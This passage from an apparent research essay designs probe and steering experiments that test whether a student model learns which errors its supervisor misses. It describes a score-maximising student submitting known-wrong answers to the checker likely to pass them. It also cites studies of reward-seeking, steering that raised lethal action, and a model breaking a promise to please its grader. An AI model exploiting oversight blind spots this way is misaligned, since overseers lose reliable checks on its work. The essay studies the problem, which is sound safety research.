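All the copies then answer the same new questions. On questions that only A misjudges, A's student should make more errors than B's student if it has inherited A's mistakes. On questions that only B misjudges, the order should reverse. With invented error rates, the result might look like this:

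| Questions | A's student errs | B's student errs |
|---|---|---|
| Only A misjudges them | 30% | 18% |
| Only B misjudges them | 17% | 31% |

Each student makes 12 to 14 percentage points more errors on its own supervisor's blind spot than the other student does. Question difficulty cannot explain this reversal, because both students answer the same questions. But the gap could arise either because one student copied its supervisor's errors or because the other learned correct answers from its supervisor. If the untrained copy gets 18% of the questions in the first row wrong, A has made its student worse at them. If the untrained copy gets 30% wrong, B has made its student better at them and A has had no effect.

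Even clear evidence of copying would not show that the students represent their supervisors. The linear student in Burns and colleagues' experiment would also have inherited whichever supervisor's errors it could reproduce, although its activations contained nothing about either of them. The next step is therefore to train supervisor-error probes on each student's activations. Let AUC(A, B) be the AUC of a probe that reads the activations of A's student and predicts B's errors. Then

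trace = [AUC(A, A) − AUC(B, A)] + [AUC(B, B) − AUC(A, B)]

Each bracket compares two students on the same questions and the same record of errors. If A's errors are easier to predict in general, both terms of the first bracket rise and the effect cancels. If one student's activations are more informative in general, that advantage is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels too. Suppose each student's activations predict its own supervisor's errors with an AUC of 0.86 and the other supervisor's with an AUC of 0.81. The trace is then 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, although topic recognition may account for most of each AUC.

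The experimenter should train a separate probe for each student, using the same number of labelled examples. If a student's activations are frozen and only a final classifier learns, the trace must be zero, however many of the supervisor's errors the classifier copies. A positive trace would therefore show that training with a particular supervisor had made that supervisor's errors easier to read from the student's activations.

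The change could still come from the student's own answers. If A's student has learned A's wrong rule for mirror-image molecules but still represents the right answer, a probe could detect A's errors from the conflict between the two. The experimenter can reduce this problem by calculating the trace only on questions that both students answer correctly. Contradictory labels might also make the student unsure about chemistry, and the probe could detect that uncertainty. To reduce this problem, the experimenter can control for each student's confidence and for the output of a probe for that student's own errors.

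If the trace remains, the student probably contains information about where its supervisor errs that its own answers and uncertainty do not reveal. This information may still be tied to the questions rather than the supervisor, and testing that would require a further swap in the prompt.

Published studies have carried out parts of this design but have not combined them. Burns and colleagues came closest. They trained one student on labels altered to have errors on the longest prompts and another on labels altered to have errors on the shortest prompts, in effect using two supervisors with equal accuracy and crossed blind spots. But they measured only accuracy and agreement with the labels, and did not train supervisor-error probes. Like Bob in the quirky models, a supervisor with flipped labels errs no matter how easy the question is.

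Li and colleagues trained copies of the same students with two kinds of faulty teacher, one that ended lists early and one that repeated an item. Both teachers made their errors at random in about a fifth of their outputs, so the type of question did not predict when an error would occur. Yang and colleagues varied the supervisor's strength without matching accuracy, and Liu and Alahi used specialists with different blind spots to train a single student. None of these experiments compared how well the activations of differently supervised students predict each supervisor's errors.

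## Rarity, ambiguity and prompt layout as rival explanations

Even when an experimenter has matched items on difficulty, the ones the supervisor misjudged may have a different layout, less familiar topics or less clear wording. A supervisor-error probe could use any of these differences. Researchers have studied the effect of layout most closely in work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt is a test and not a real request. They train probes to predict from the model's activations whether a prompt is a test, but tests also tend to have a distinctive layout, which the probes could be detecting instead.

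### Layout

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied layout and context independently, where context means whether a prompt comes from a test or from someone who wants help. The ordinary evaluation prompts were multiple-choice questions and word problems from three benchmarks. The ordinary deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. To produce deployment prompts with a benchmark layout, a language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions. The free-form evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark.

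The median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median user request had 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length. Devbunova sorted the prompts into 30 bins by length and drew as many user requests as benchmark questions from each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. The standard probe, a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to separate these two groups. A "paired" probe learned from all four groups, so layout no longer indicated context. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as evaluations.

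| Prompts | Layout | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Rewritten user requests | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Free-form | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Free-form | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe classified prompts by their layout. With four groups of equal size, it would get the context right only 51% of the time. Tone had almost no effect, and the probe still classified user requests as deployment after they were rewritten in academic prose. At first, some of the rewritten questions included an answer, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. An experimenter who didn't check for this would have underestimated the effect of layout.

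Two of the labels are debatable. A user request with four answer options looks like a test, so a model good at recognising tests might reasonably take it for one. The opening line of a dialogue, with no question attached, gives a model little reason to suspect a test. The paired probe's success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. Both deployment groups came from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group did, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising what ShareGPT users tend to ask about.

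Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 32 open models to classify Devbunova's prompts, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.622. On another set of 400 questions, probes kept an AUC of at least 0.98 when the researchers reworded the test questions, although the rewording cut one model's own accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338. But one class in that set consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that word counts alone separate the two with an AUC of 0.993. The rewording may have left much of this difference in place, so the probes could have kept their high AUC without representing evaluation.

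### Matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reduced this problem by building their probe from 16 matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one told the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for the second prompt from those for the first and averaged over the pairs, so whatever the two prompts had in common mostly cancelled. In all six models tested, the resulting direction separated benchmark prompts from user conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

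The researchers then checked whether the probe predicted when a model would mention being tested. Each model answered 1,000 prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rated the test awareness in each reply from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's replies got a 0. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, it was lower than the best correlation from random directions. In the other two, it was slightly higher (0.188 compared with 0.134, and 0.159 compared with 0.124).

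These correlations are low partly because so few replies had a rating above 0. If a share p of replies do, and each reply counts separately, the correlation is approximately

ρ = (2 × AUC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

In Qwen3-32B, p was about 0.053, so even a perfect probe could reach only 0.39. The observed 0.188 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74, and the random directions' 0.134 to about 0.67. Their AUC is well above 0.5 partly because it is the best result across many layers and ten random draws. The prompts also came in six types, which even a random direction might partly separate.

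Adding the direction to the activations did change what the models wrote. Pushing three of the models towards "evaluation" raised their average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. A direction can therefore influence a model's output without predicting when that output will occur. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with probes for unspoken awareness in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained a model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and none of ten linear probes could reliably predict the symbol.

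### What carries over to supervisors

A supervisor-error probe can have the same layout problem. Suppose a supervisor misjudges 40% of 200 answers that contain a table and 10% of 200 answers in plain prose. A score that detects only tables would predict the supervisor's errors with an AUC of 0.70. The experimenter can write every answer in both layouts, but must collect a new verdict from the supervisor on each version, because the layout may affect whether the supervisor errs.

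Experimenters can observe a supervisor's errors, but they cannot directly observe whether a model took a prompt for a test, so most of these studies label prompts by their source. The weak association between probe scores and verbalised awareness is therefore little evidence of how well a probe can predict a supervisor's errors. It does suggest that asking the student what its supervisor will miss would be a poor way to check the probe.

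Matched pairs need a modification before they can be used in a supervisor swap. Suppose each pair sets the same item but names supervisor A, who is weak at chemistry, in one prompt and supervisor B, who is weak at law, in the other. The difference in activations on item i might be

h(i, A) − h(i, B) = n + xᵢ r

where n is the effect of the name, r is a direction for "this judge will miss it", and xᵢ is +1 for chemistry and −1 for law. Averaging over equal numbers of chemistry and law items cancels r and leaves only n, so the usual method would find the judge's name and miss the judge's competence. To recover r, the experimenter should average the two subjects separately, subtract the law average from the chemistry average, and halve the result.

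### Rarity

Matching items on difficulty doesn't match them on rarity, because a question about a familiar topic can be as hard as one about an obscure topic. This matters because rarity strongly affects probes for a model's own errors.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements, such as where a person was born. They blocked the models' attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city. They called the other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations, since the model relied less on anything it had stored about the subject. The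 table shows the AUC for distinguishing each kind from right answers.

| Score | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

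The probes worked well only when the model had little to recall. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect recall, not truth. Part of this result follows from their definition, which counts a hallucination as associated when it relies on the subject at least as much as right answers typically do. The last-token probe's score of 0.69 suggests that the activations contain at least a little information beyond recall.

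The last row is the most worrying for supervisor-error probes, because page views contain no information from the model. LLaMA gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated wrong answers. With errors mixed in those proportions, page views alone would detect them with an AUC of about 0.81. A weaker supervisor is also likely to err on obscure subjects, so a supervisor-error probe could achieve a similar AUC by detecting how well known the subject is.

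The signal a probe reads may also differ between well-known and obscure subjects. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) blocked the flow of information from the key words in a question and checked whether a probe for wrong answers changed its prediction. Predictions that changed tended to concern well-known subjects, while those that stayed the same more often concerned obscure ones and seemed to depend on the text of the answer itself. A classifier trained on the activations could distinguish the two cases with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.93. Using a separate probe for each case raised the AUC for detecting wrong answers by 0.02 to 0.04 in two models. Experimenters should therefore report a supervisor-error probe's results separately for well-known and obscure subjects.

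To match items on topic frequency, the experimenter can look up the average monthly Wikipedia page views for each question's main subject, such as protactinium. If the student's training data are public, counting mentions in them would be better. When a question has several subjects, the rarest is probably the most relevant. The experimenter then sorts the items into narrow bands by the logarithm of the count, since going from 10 views to 100 matters more than going from 10,000 to 10,090. Within each band, the experimenter keeps equal numbers of misjudged and correctly judged items.

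Suppose a supervisor misjudges 60 of 100 items on rare topics and 30 of 300 on common ones. Rarity alone would predict its errors with an AUC of 0.77. Matching would keep 40 errors and 40 correct verdicts on rare topics, and 30 of each on common topics. This would lower the AUC for rarity to 0.50 but discard 260 of the 400 items.

Matching questions on rarity can also remove a real signal of the supervisor's competence. A supervisor may misjudge questions about protactinium because it has read little about the element, which is a fact about the supervisor as well as the topic. A probe that still works after matching must be using more than rarity, but the student might still represent what this supervisor has never learned even if the probe stops working.

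### Ambiguity

Disagreement among annotators is a simple measure of an item's ambiguity, but annotators may also disagree because some are more skilled or more lenient than others. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 and 0.75 in two batches labelled by annotators 1, 2 and 3, but only 0.22 and 0.28 in two batches labelled by annotators 3, 4 and 5. The guidelines were the same, and the paper attributes the gap to who did the labelling, not to the topic. Using disagreement to measure ambiguity would wrongly suggest that the second pair of batches was much more ambiguous.

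A single annotator can lower agreement. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

Having the same person label an answer more than once helps separate these causes. Suppose ten judges label an answer pass or fail and split evenly. They might all be guessing, or five might always pass it and five always fail it. If they label it again a few weeks later, judges who are guessing will contradict themselves about half the time, while judges with settled views will not. An AI judge running without randomness will repeat its verdict either way, so the experimenter should vary its instructions or sample several verdicts.

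Annotators can judge an ambiguous item consistently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that annotators made more errors on ambiguous items when scored against a shared answer key, but fewer when scored against their own self-evaluations (odds ratio 0.68, interval 0.50 to 0.92). The annotators may have interpreted the ambiguous items differently from one another, while each kept to one interpretation. Experts are not always consistent, however. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but changed labels in every myth.

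If a supervisor keeps making the same error, it may have a blind spot or may be interpreting the question in a defensible way. Experts can read the supervisor's reasons and decide whether any accepted convention supports its verdict. They should do this without seeing the probe's score. They might accept more than one answer for the oxidation state of sulfur in thiosulfate. They would not accept (R)-2-butanol as the product in the mirror-image question, since no convention makes it correct.

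Rewording the question is another way to test whether ambiguity caused the supervisor's error. For example, "What is the average oxidation state of sulfur in thiosulfate?" allows only one convention. If the supervisor judges the answer to this version correctly, the original wording probably caused the error. If it still errs while other supervisors of similar overall accuracy do not, it more likely has a blind spot. The student must also answer the reworded question, because the new wording will change its activations.

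The pattern of disagreement over time can also help distinguish ambiguous text from careless annotation. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes annotators of political texts in Setswana who confused "negative" with "neutral" in every batch. The paper attributes this to indirect language in the texts. In later batches, confusion increased between all the labels, which suggests that the annotators became less careful.

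### Baselines for the probe

An AUC of 0.5 is too low a baseline for a probe if the experimenter has chosen the best of many layers. Noël showed this using evaluation-awareness scores that Manek had published earlier in 2026. Noël randomly swapped the labels within each pair of prompts, so that the labels no longer separated evaluation from deployment, and then rebuilt the probe directions. The new directions still scored 70% to 116% as far from chance as the published ones. For one model, the published score was equivalent to an AUC of 0.69, while the swapped labels gave 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt format. An experimenter should therefore set the baseline by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with shuffled labels.

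Shuffling labels item by item doesn't test for topic recognition. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a stricter method, the control task, for probes that read grammar. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) explains that the control task shuffles the labels between words, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

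For supervisor errors, the control could be an invented judge. The experimenter divides the items into narrow topics, shuffles the real supervisor's error rates between the topics, and draws a new record of errors from the shuffled rates. Then

selectivity = AUC for the real supervisor − AUC for the invented judge

The student cannot have learned anything about an invented judge. If the AUCs for predicting the real supervisor's errors and the invented judge's errors are equal, the activations identify topics well enough to predict almost any record of errors, and the real supervisor's AUC is not evidence of anything beyond that. Positive selectivity, meaning a higher AUC for the real supervisor than for the invented judge, could still come from difficulty, which affects the real supervisor's errors but not the invented judge's.

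Text-only and topic baselines can also be hard to beat. When Pimentel and colleagues favoured simple probes, a representation that recorded only which word was present almost always seemed to contain more grammatical information than the representations of BERT, an early language model.

A separate test should use topics that did not appear in training, so that the probe cannot rely on a memorised link between topic and error. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, ran a test like this on 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. They trained probes on the activations of seven models to predict each writer's proficiency. They tested the probes first on new essays from the same collections, then on a collection left out of training, and measured agreement with the human ratings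 using a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Familiar collections | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Essay, sentence and word length only | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes beat the simple length measures by 0.141 on familiar collections, but by only 0.043 on new ones. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had mostly learned features of particular collections, such as their topics and languages. The collections also differed in how people rated the essays and in the range of proficiency, which can lower kappa even if a probe is equally good. These differences may explain why the length measures also did worse on new collections, but the probes' scores fell more.

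A supervisor-error probe that works on new topics may still be detecting difficulty, since every topic has easy and hard questions. Testing it on a disagreement subset from new topics addresses both difficulty and memorised topics. Suppose supervisor A is weak at chemistry and music, and supervisor B is weak at law and botany. The experimenter trains the probes on music and botany, then tests them on chemistry and law items that only one supervisor misjudges. If the supervisors' error rates are matched as before, neither difficulty nor memorised topics can explain an AUC above 0.5. A chance resemblance between the training and test topics still could, so the experimenter should repeat the test with many pairs of training and test topics.

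## An experiment that holds difficulty fixed and varies the checker

The table compares the main designs that bear on the question. "Behaviour" means anything the model writes, as opposed to its internal state.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Measured | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Encode Their Failures* | Problems | Whose difficulty the probe predicts | Activations | Wording of the problems |
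| Ashuach and colleagues | Questions | Whose activations the probe reads | Activations | Reversed signal in the other model |
| Mallen and colleagues | Questions | Named character | Activations | The answer the model is about to give |
| Zhu and colleagues | Story and claim | What a character saw | Both | A belief about one fact, not a record of errors |
| Devbunova | Prompt length | Layout and context | Activations | Source of the prompts |
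| Heidari and colleagues | Task | User or evaluator | Both | Response to the word "evaluator" |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Questions | User's biography | Behaviour | Stereotype or role-play |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Questions | User's job | Both | Association between job and question |
| Burns and colleagues | Questions and error rate | Pattern of the supervisor's errors | Behaviour | Copying errors without representing the supervisor |

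None of these studies kept an answer fixed, changed who would check it, and compared the student's activations with a record of what each checker gets wrong. An experiment that did so could use the supervisors from the chemistry and law example.

### Checkers and items

Supervisor A errs on half the chemistry items and an eighth of the law items, and B does the reverse. An experimenter could produce such a pair by fine-tuning two copies of a small model to judge answers, with little chemistry in A's training data and little law in B's. The copies would share most other traits. The experimenter would still have to measure their errors, because a copy may judge chemistry well from what it learned before fine-tuning. A and B should match in overall accuracy and in how often they pass wrong answers and fail right ones.

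The student answers each question once, from a prompt that doesn't mention a checker, and both checkers judge that answer. The experimenter then inserts the same answer after each version of the prompt and records the student's activations at the end of the answer. If the student wrote a new answer for each checker, the probe might respond to differences between the answers.

With the question and answer fixed, difficulty alone cannot change the probe's reading. Chemistry and law items should still be equally difficult, because difficulty can alter the effect of a swap. Suppose the student represents A as careless in general, and this raises the reading by k × b_i, where b_i is the difficulty of checking item i. The rise on chemistry would then exceed the rise on law by

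k × (average difficulty of chemistry − average difficulty of law)

If k is 0.5 and chemistry is one logit harder, the excess is 0.5 logits, even though the student represents nothing about A's subjects. Matching the subjects on difficulty removes this excess.

The experimenter should match items on both other AI checkers' errors and difficulty for people, because difficulty for models and for people can diverge. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a probe's predictions of difficulty for GPT-OSS had a rank correlation with difficulty for people of about 0.65 when the model used low reasoning effort, but only about 0.45 when it used high effort. Rarity and ambiguity could also distort the effect of a swap, so the two subjects should match in Wikipedia page views and in how consistently judges label the same answer when they see it twice.

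### A record instead of a title

The prompt could describe each checker by a record of past judgements. This largely avoids a problem with titles such as "chemistry professor", which would let the student respond to the overlap between the title and the question. The record could list 20 earlier answers, ten in chemistry and ten in law, with the checker's verdict on each and whether that verdict was right. Checkers A and B judge the same answers and each make six mistakes. A makes five in chemistry and one in law, and B makes one in chemistry and five in law. A is called "Checker 1" in some prompts and "Checker 2" in others, and B takes the other name, so neither name always goes with the same record.

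Twenty verdicts are enough to tell the supervisors apart. For a reader who knows both supervisors' error rates, A's record multiplies the odds that it came from A rather than B by

(0.5/0.125)⁵ × (0.5/0.875)⁵ × (0.125/0.5) × (0.875/0.5)⁹ = 2,401

The student doesn't know these rates, but it can see from the notes where the mistakes are. A harder version leaves out the notes, so the student has to recognise the mistaken verdicts itself. This is closer to real training, where a student learns about its supervisor only if it knows some of the right answers.

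### The main quantity

It is safer to train the probe on prompts about other supervisors, whose blind spots are in subjects such as music, botany and history, and then apply it unchanged to A and B. A large network's activations contain many incidental combinations of features, and a probe with thousands of weights, if trained on prompts about A and B, might find one that is active for A with chemistry and for B with law.

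Testing a supervisor-error probe on unseen supervisors is demanding, because the probe could work for every supervisor in its training data and still fail for A and B. Devbunova's paired probe failed in a similar way. It separated context from layout on new prompts from the sources it was trained on, but it classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations.

The experimenter should also choose the layer using only the other supervisors. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUC exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin, because probes on later layers generalised less predictably.

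Let s(chemistry, A) be the probe's average reading, in logits, on chemistry items when the prompt contains A's record. The main quantity is

D = [s(chemistry, A) − s(chemistry, B)] − [s(law, A) − s(law, B)]

With invented readings, the result might look like this:

| Items | A checks | B checks | Change from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | −0.5 | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | −1.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

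Here D is 1.1 − (−1.0) = 2.1. If the readings matched the supervisors' real error rates, they would change by a little over 2 logits in each subject, and D would be 4.3. The measured D is about half of that, but regularised probes tend to underestimate differences, so this fraction may not show how much of the difference between the supervisors the student's activations capture. The sign of D and its size relative to controls are more informative.

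The hypotheses predict different patterns:

| What the probe reads | Change on chemistry | Change on law | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prestige of the name | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Competence in each subject | +1.1 | −1.0 | 2.1 |

Recognising the topic gave an AUC of 0.90 on the disagreement subset in the earlier example, but it gives a D of zero here. A general impression that one checker is less reliable also gives a D of zero.

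A large D could have a simpler explanation than a model of competence, because the student may only associate chemistry answers with the word "mistake", which often accompanies them in A's record. A control record could use the same pattern of marks to show which verdicts arrived late instead of which were mistaken. If D is just as large for late verdicts, the probe is detecting an association between a subject and a mark. Another check is to make A's blind spot narrower. If all of A's chemistry mistakes concern mirror-image molecules, the probe's reading should rise for new answers about mirror images but not for other chemistry.

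### Records that contradict the name

Job titles are a poor way to introduce the checkers, but they are useful for testing whether the record matters. The experimenter can describe the checker as a lawyer or a chemist and pair each title with each record. The invented figures below are the average reading on chemistry minus the average reading on law.

| Title | A's record (weak at chemistry) | B's record (weak at law) |
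|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| Chemist | +0.6 | −1.6 |

Replacing B's record with A's raises the figure by 2.2 under either title, and replacing "chemist" with "lawyer" raises it by 1.2 with either record. If the titles always matched the records, the experimenter would see a difference of 1.8 − (−1.6) = 3.4 and could not tell how much of it came from the record and how much from the title. When the titles contradict the records, the difference is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, which is still positive because the record has a larger effect than the title. A title is evidence about a checker, so some effect is reasonable, but it should shrink as the record gets longer.

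Swapping the checker can easily change two things at once, even without titles. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B with 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that a script would verify the answer, and the other said that a human would evaluate it. Adding the average difference in activations (script minus human) made the model more likely to take lethal action in a simulated scenario.

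A reader of that post pointed out that the prompts also changed the criterion, since a script suggests exact correctness and a human suggests overall quality. The reader tested each combination of criterion and evaluator on 48 tasks and found that the original direction had a cosine of 0.76 with the criterion direction and 0.66 with the evaluator direction. The reader then removed the overlap between those two directions and steered the model with each. At low strength, moving from quality to correctness raised the rate of lethal action from 56% to 78%, while moving from human to machine left it at 72%. For reward hacking, the evaluator had the larger effect. Prompts about A and B should therefore state the same criterion in the same words.

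### Whether the student uses the information

To test whether the student's representation of its checker affects its behavior, the experimenter can let it either submit an answer or reply "I don't know." Suppose it gains a point if the checker passes the answer, loses a point if the checker fails it, and gets nothing for "I don't know." Suppose also that the student can detect that its answer to a hard chemistry question is wrong, and assume that the supervisors' overall error rates apply to wrong answers. A would pass the answer 70% of the time, for an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. B would pass it 20% of the time, for an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A student that maximizes its expected score and accurately represents its checkers' error rates should submit the answer to A but not to B, and should do the opposite with an equivalent answer in law.

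An honest student might use the same information to warn checker A about a kind of error A tends to miss. The experimenter should therefore count warnings as well as bad submissions. A student that neither gives warnings nor makes bad submissions may still represent the checkers' limits.

The next test is to transplant the supervisor-related part of the activations from one prompt to another. Let r̂ be a direction of length 1, estimated on other items by subtracting the average effect of the swap on law from its average effect on chemistry. For one item, let h_A and h_B be the activations with each supervisor's record in the prompt. The transplant replaces h_A with

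h′ = h_A + [(h_B − h_A) · r̂] r̂

This copies only the component along r̂, because copying all the activations would carry over everything else that differs between the prompts. The experimenter should apply the change at every position from the end of the prompt onwards, because the student could otherwise attend to A's record and recover the original information.

Suppose that, without a transplant, the student submits 60% of its wrong chemistry answers when A is the checker and 25% when B is, with the figures reversed for law. Copying B's component into prompts about A should lower the chemistry figure from 60% towards 25% and raise the law figure from 25% towards 60%. A transplant that only damaged the student's reasoning would be unlikely to move the two figures in opposite directions.

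Two controls are essential. Copying from another prompt about A should have little effect, and so should a change of the same size in a random direction. However, random directions sometimes have large effects. In the reader's experiments with Qwen, steering at high strength along a random direction gave a leaking rate of 94% in a simulated scenario with one sign and 48% with the other.

We can also test the student by erasing the difficulty direction. If its choices depend on who will check, the reversal between chemistry and law should remain. But D may fall even if difficulty did not cause it, because the direction for "this checker will miss it" may overlap with the direction for "this is hard". If the cosine between them is 0.6, projecting out difficulty removes 0.6² = 36% of the swap's effect along the "this checker will miss it" direction, so we would expect D to fall partially.

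Erasing the difficulty representation might also change the student's answers, not only its decision to submit them, since Lugoloobi and Russell found that pushing a model towards "easy" improved its accuracy. Keeping the answers fixed avoids this problem when measuring D. The experimenter should compare A with B after the same erasure when measuring submissions.

### When steering fails

A failed intervention may reveal little, as a medical study shows. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and called the wrong attempts on these questions overthinking. A probe distinguished them from other wrong attempts with 71.6% accuracy, a reliable but modest improvement over the 66.7% from always choosing the more common kind.

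Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model with directions based on its failures, but none reliably improved its accuracy on 1,273 test questions. A coding error probably doesn't explain this, since the same method could steer the model's refusals, and the interventions Liu examined more closely changed between 38% and 56% of its answers. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. About 88% of the overthinking direction coincided with the general difference between right and wrong answers, so erasing it may have removed information the model needed.

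The erasure method may also matter. Liu projected out the difference between the average activations of two groups. LEACE, which removes a property while changing the activations as little as possible, might have done less damage. A small nonlinear correction, which Liu trained on examples of right and wrong attempts, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so at least some of the failures could be corrected.

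A supervisor experiment should therefore include a positive control like Liu's refusal test. Even then, a null result would be only weak evidence that the student doesn't use the information.

In other cases, steering away from a grader-related direction changes behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes tests on another version of the same model. To get the steering directions, the researchers took the activations for a plain statement that the assistant was writing code and subtracted those for statements that it was writing code in training and would be graded, or was exploiting its judge. Steering against grading made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. The model's reward also fell, most of all with the most specific direction.

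These directions concern being graded, not what a particular grader misses. They also cannot explain all the differences in behaviour, because when Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became less common but measured awareness of grading fell only modestly.

### Changing beliefs through training

Another option is to change what the student believes about its checkers and observe what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this for beliefs about graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs. They generated thousands of fictional news articles, memos and other documents about what the grader rewards and what another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader wanted some behaviour f and the other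 party wanted the opposite. Another copy trained on documents with these preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy does f, then

gap = logit R(grader wants f, other party opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes f, other party wants it)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. One test used checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 logits.

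The documents have to describe two parties because of a problem the researchers call belief transfer. When the documents in preliminary tests described only one party's preference, the models inferred that other parties shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

Belief transfer would be especially harmful in a test of supervisor competence, because a student that reads only that A misses errors in chemistry might conclude that chemistry is hard for anyone to check. The remedy is to train one copy of the student on documents in which A is weak at chemistry and B at law, and another on documents in which the weaknesses are swapped. Chemistry is then equally hard in both fictional worlds. The documents should describe the checkers' mistakes but never how an AI system responds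 to them, because the student might imitate that response. The test prompts would give only the checker's name, and D should be positive in one copy and negative in the other.

Højmark and colleagues validated their method on models trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. An experimenter could similarly train a student to exploit a known blind spot and check whether the design detects it. This would help interpret null results, because models sometimes fail during a task to recall implanted facts that they can state when asked directly.

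### How many items and checkers

Measuring D takes fewer items than measuring behaviour. Suppose the effect of a swap on the reading has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits across items. For an 80% chance of detecting a D of 0.5, the number of items needed in each subject is about

(2.8 × 1.5 × √2 / 0.5)² ≈ 141

For bad submissions, the corresponding quantity is a difference between two differences in percentages. If the student submits about half its wrong answers, detecting a combined difference of 10 percentage points takes about (2.8/0.10)² = 784 wrong answers in each subject. A student that gets 20% of items wrong would need to attempt about 3,900 items per subject. The number needed may be lower, because this calculation treats the student's choices for A and for B on the same item as independent.

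Adding items does not make up for having only two supervisors. If D varies between pairs of supervisors with a standard deviation of 0.8, six pairs leave a standard error of at least 0.33, however many items each pair judges. Twenty pairs would reduce that minimum to 0.18. The experimenter should also write several records of answers for each supervisor, since the student may respond to something peculiar to one record.

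Low power also limits what null results can show. Liu estimates that each steering test had about a 20% chance of detecting an effect. If the 29 tests were independent, all of them would miss a real effect just 0.15% of the time (0.8²⁹). But the tests shared questions and used related directions, so their combined null results are weaker evidence against an effect than this figure suggests.

### Whether telling the student creates the representation

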